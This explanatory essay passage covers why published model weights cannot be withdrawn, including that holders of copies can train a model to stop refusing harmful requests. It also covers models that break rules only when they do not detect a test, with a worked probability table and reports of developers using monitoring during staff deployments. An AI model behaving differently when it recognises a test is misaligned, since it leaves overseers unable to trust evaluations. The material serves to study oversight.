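A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations with the government's approval. The suspension worked because customers had no copies of the weights, though defenders also lost access.

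Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere. The developer can delete the download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot change or remove other people's copies. People who have copies can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A halt system like Control Room could not stop these copies, because they run on engines that do not require its permission. Stolen weights create the same problem.

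Publishing a model's weights can greatly increase how long harm continues before someone stops it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling $10 million of harm a month. The expected harm is $500,000 if the developer can withdraw the model after one month, but $12 million if copies circulate for two years before defences catch up. Publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can provide warning signs before the largest one comes out, but the developer can't withdraw any version it has published.

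Published weights can't be withdrawn, so people who rely on a model can keep using a version after its developer has moved on to a newer one, and return to it if an upgrade goes wrong. For a model with modest abilities, that may matter more than the developer's power to withdraw it. The case for publishing is much weaker if the model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Good behaviour in tests that the model recognises

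Before widening a model's access, a developer needs evidence that the model will use that access well. Testing in a sealed environment provides limited evidence, because the model has no opportunity to misuse a live website or a real customer's records. The evidence is weaker still if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in ten has a fault that makes it break a rule in 1% of tasks, but never when it detects a test. Developers test each model on 300 tasks, and models without the fault always pass.

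| Share of tests the faulty model recognises | Chance that it passes all 300 | Chance that a model which passed has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 22% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 74% | 7.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If the faulty model recognises 90% of the tests as tests, developers need ten times as many to get the same evidence as they would if it recognised none. If it recognises all of them, a perfect score is no evidence of whether the model is faulty, however many tests they run.

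OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it had seen in GPT-6 Astra. But recognising a test does not always make a model behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because they had misjudged what the test was measuring. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so developers can use such tests to compare models. They have less basis for estimating how often one will misbehave after release.

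Staff use can supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that employees had been given limited access to. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. OpenAI then recreated some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because these tests came from real work, they should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested than invented situations would.
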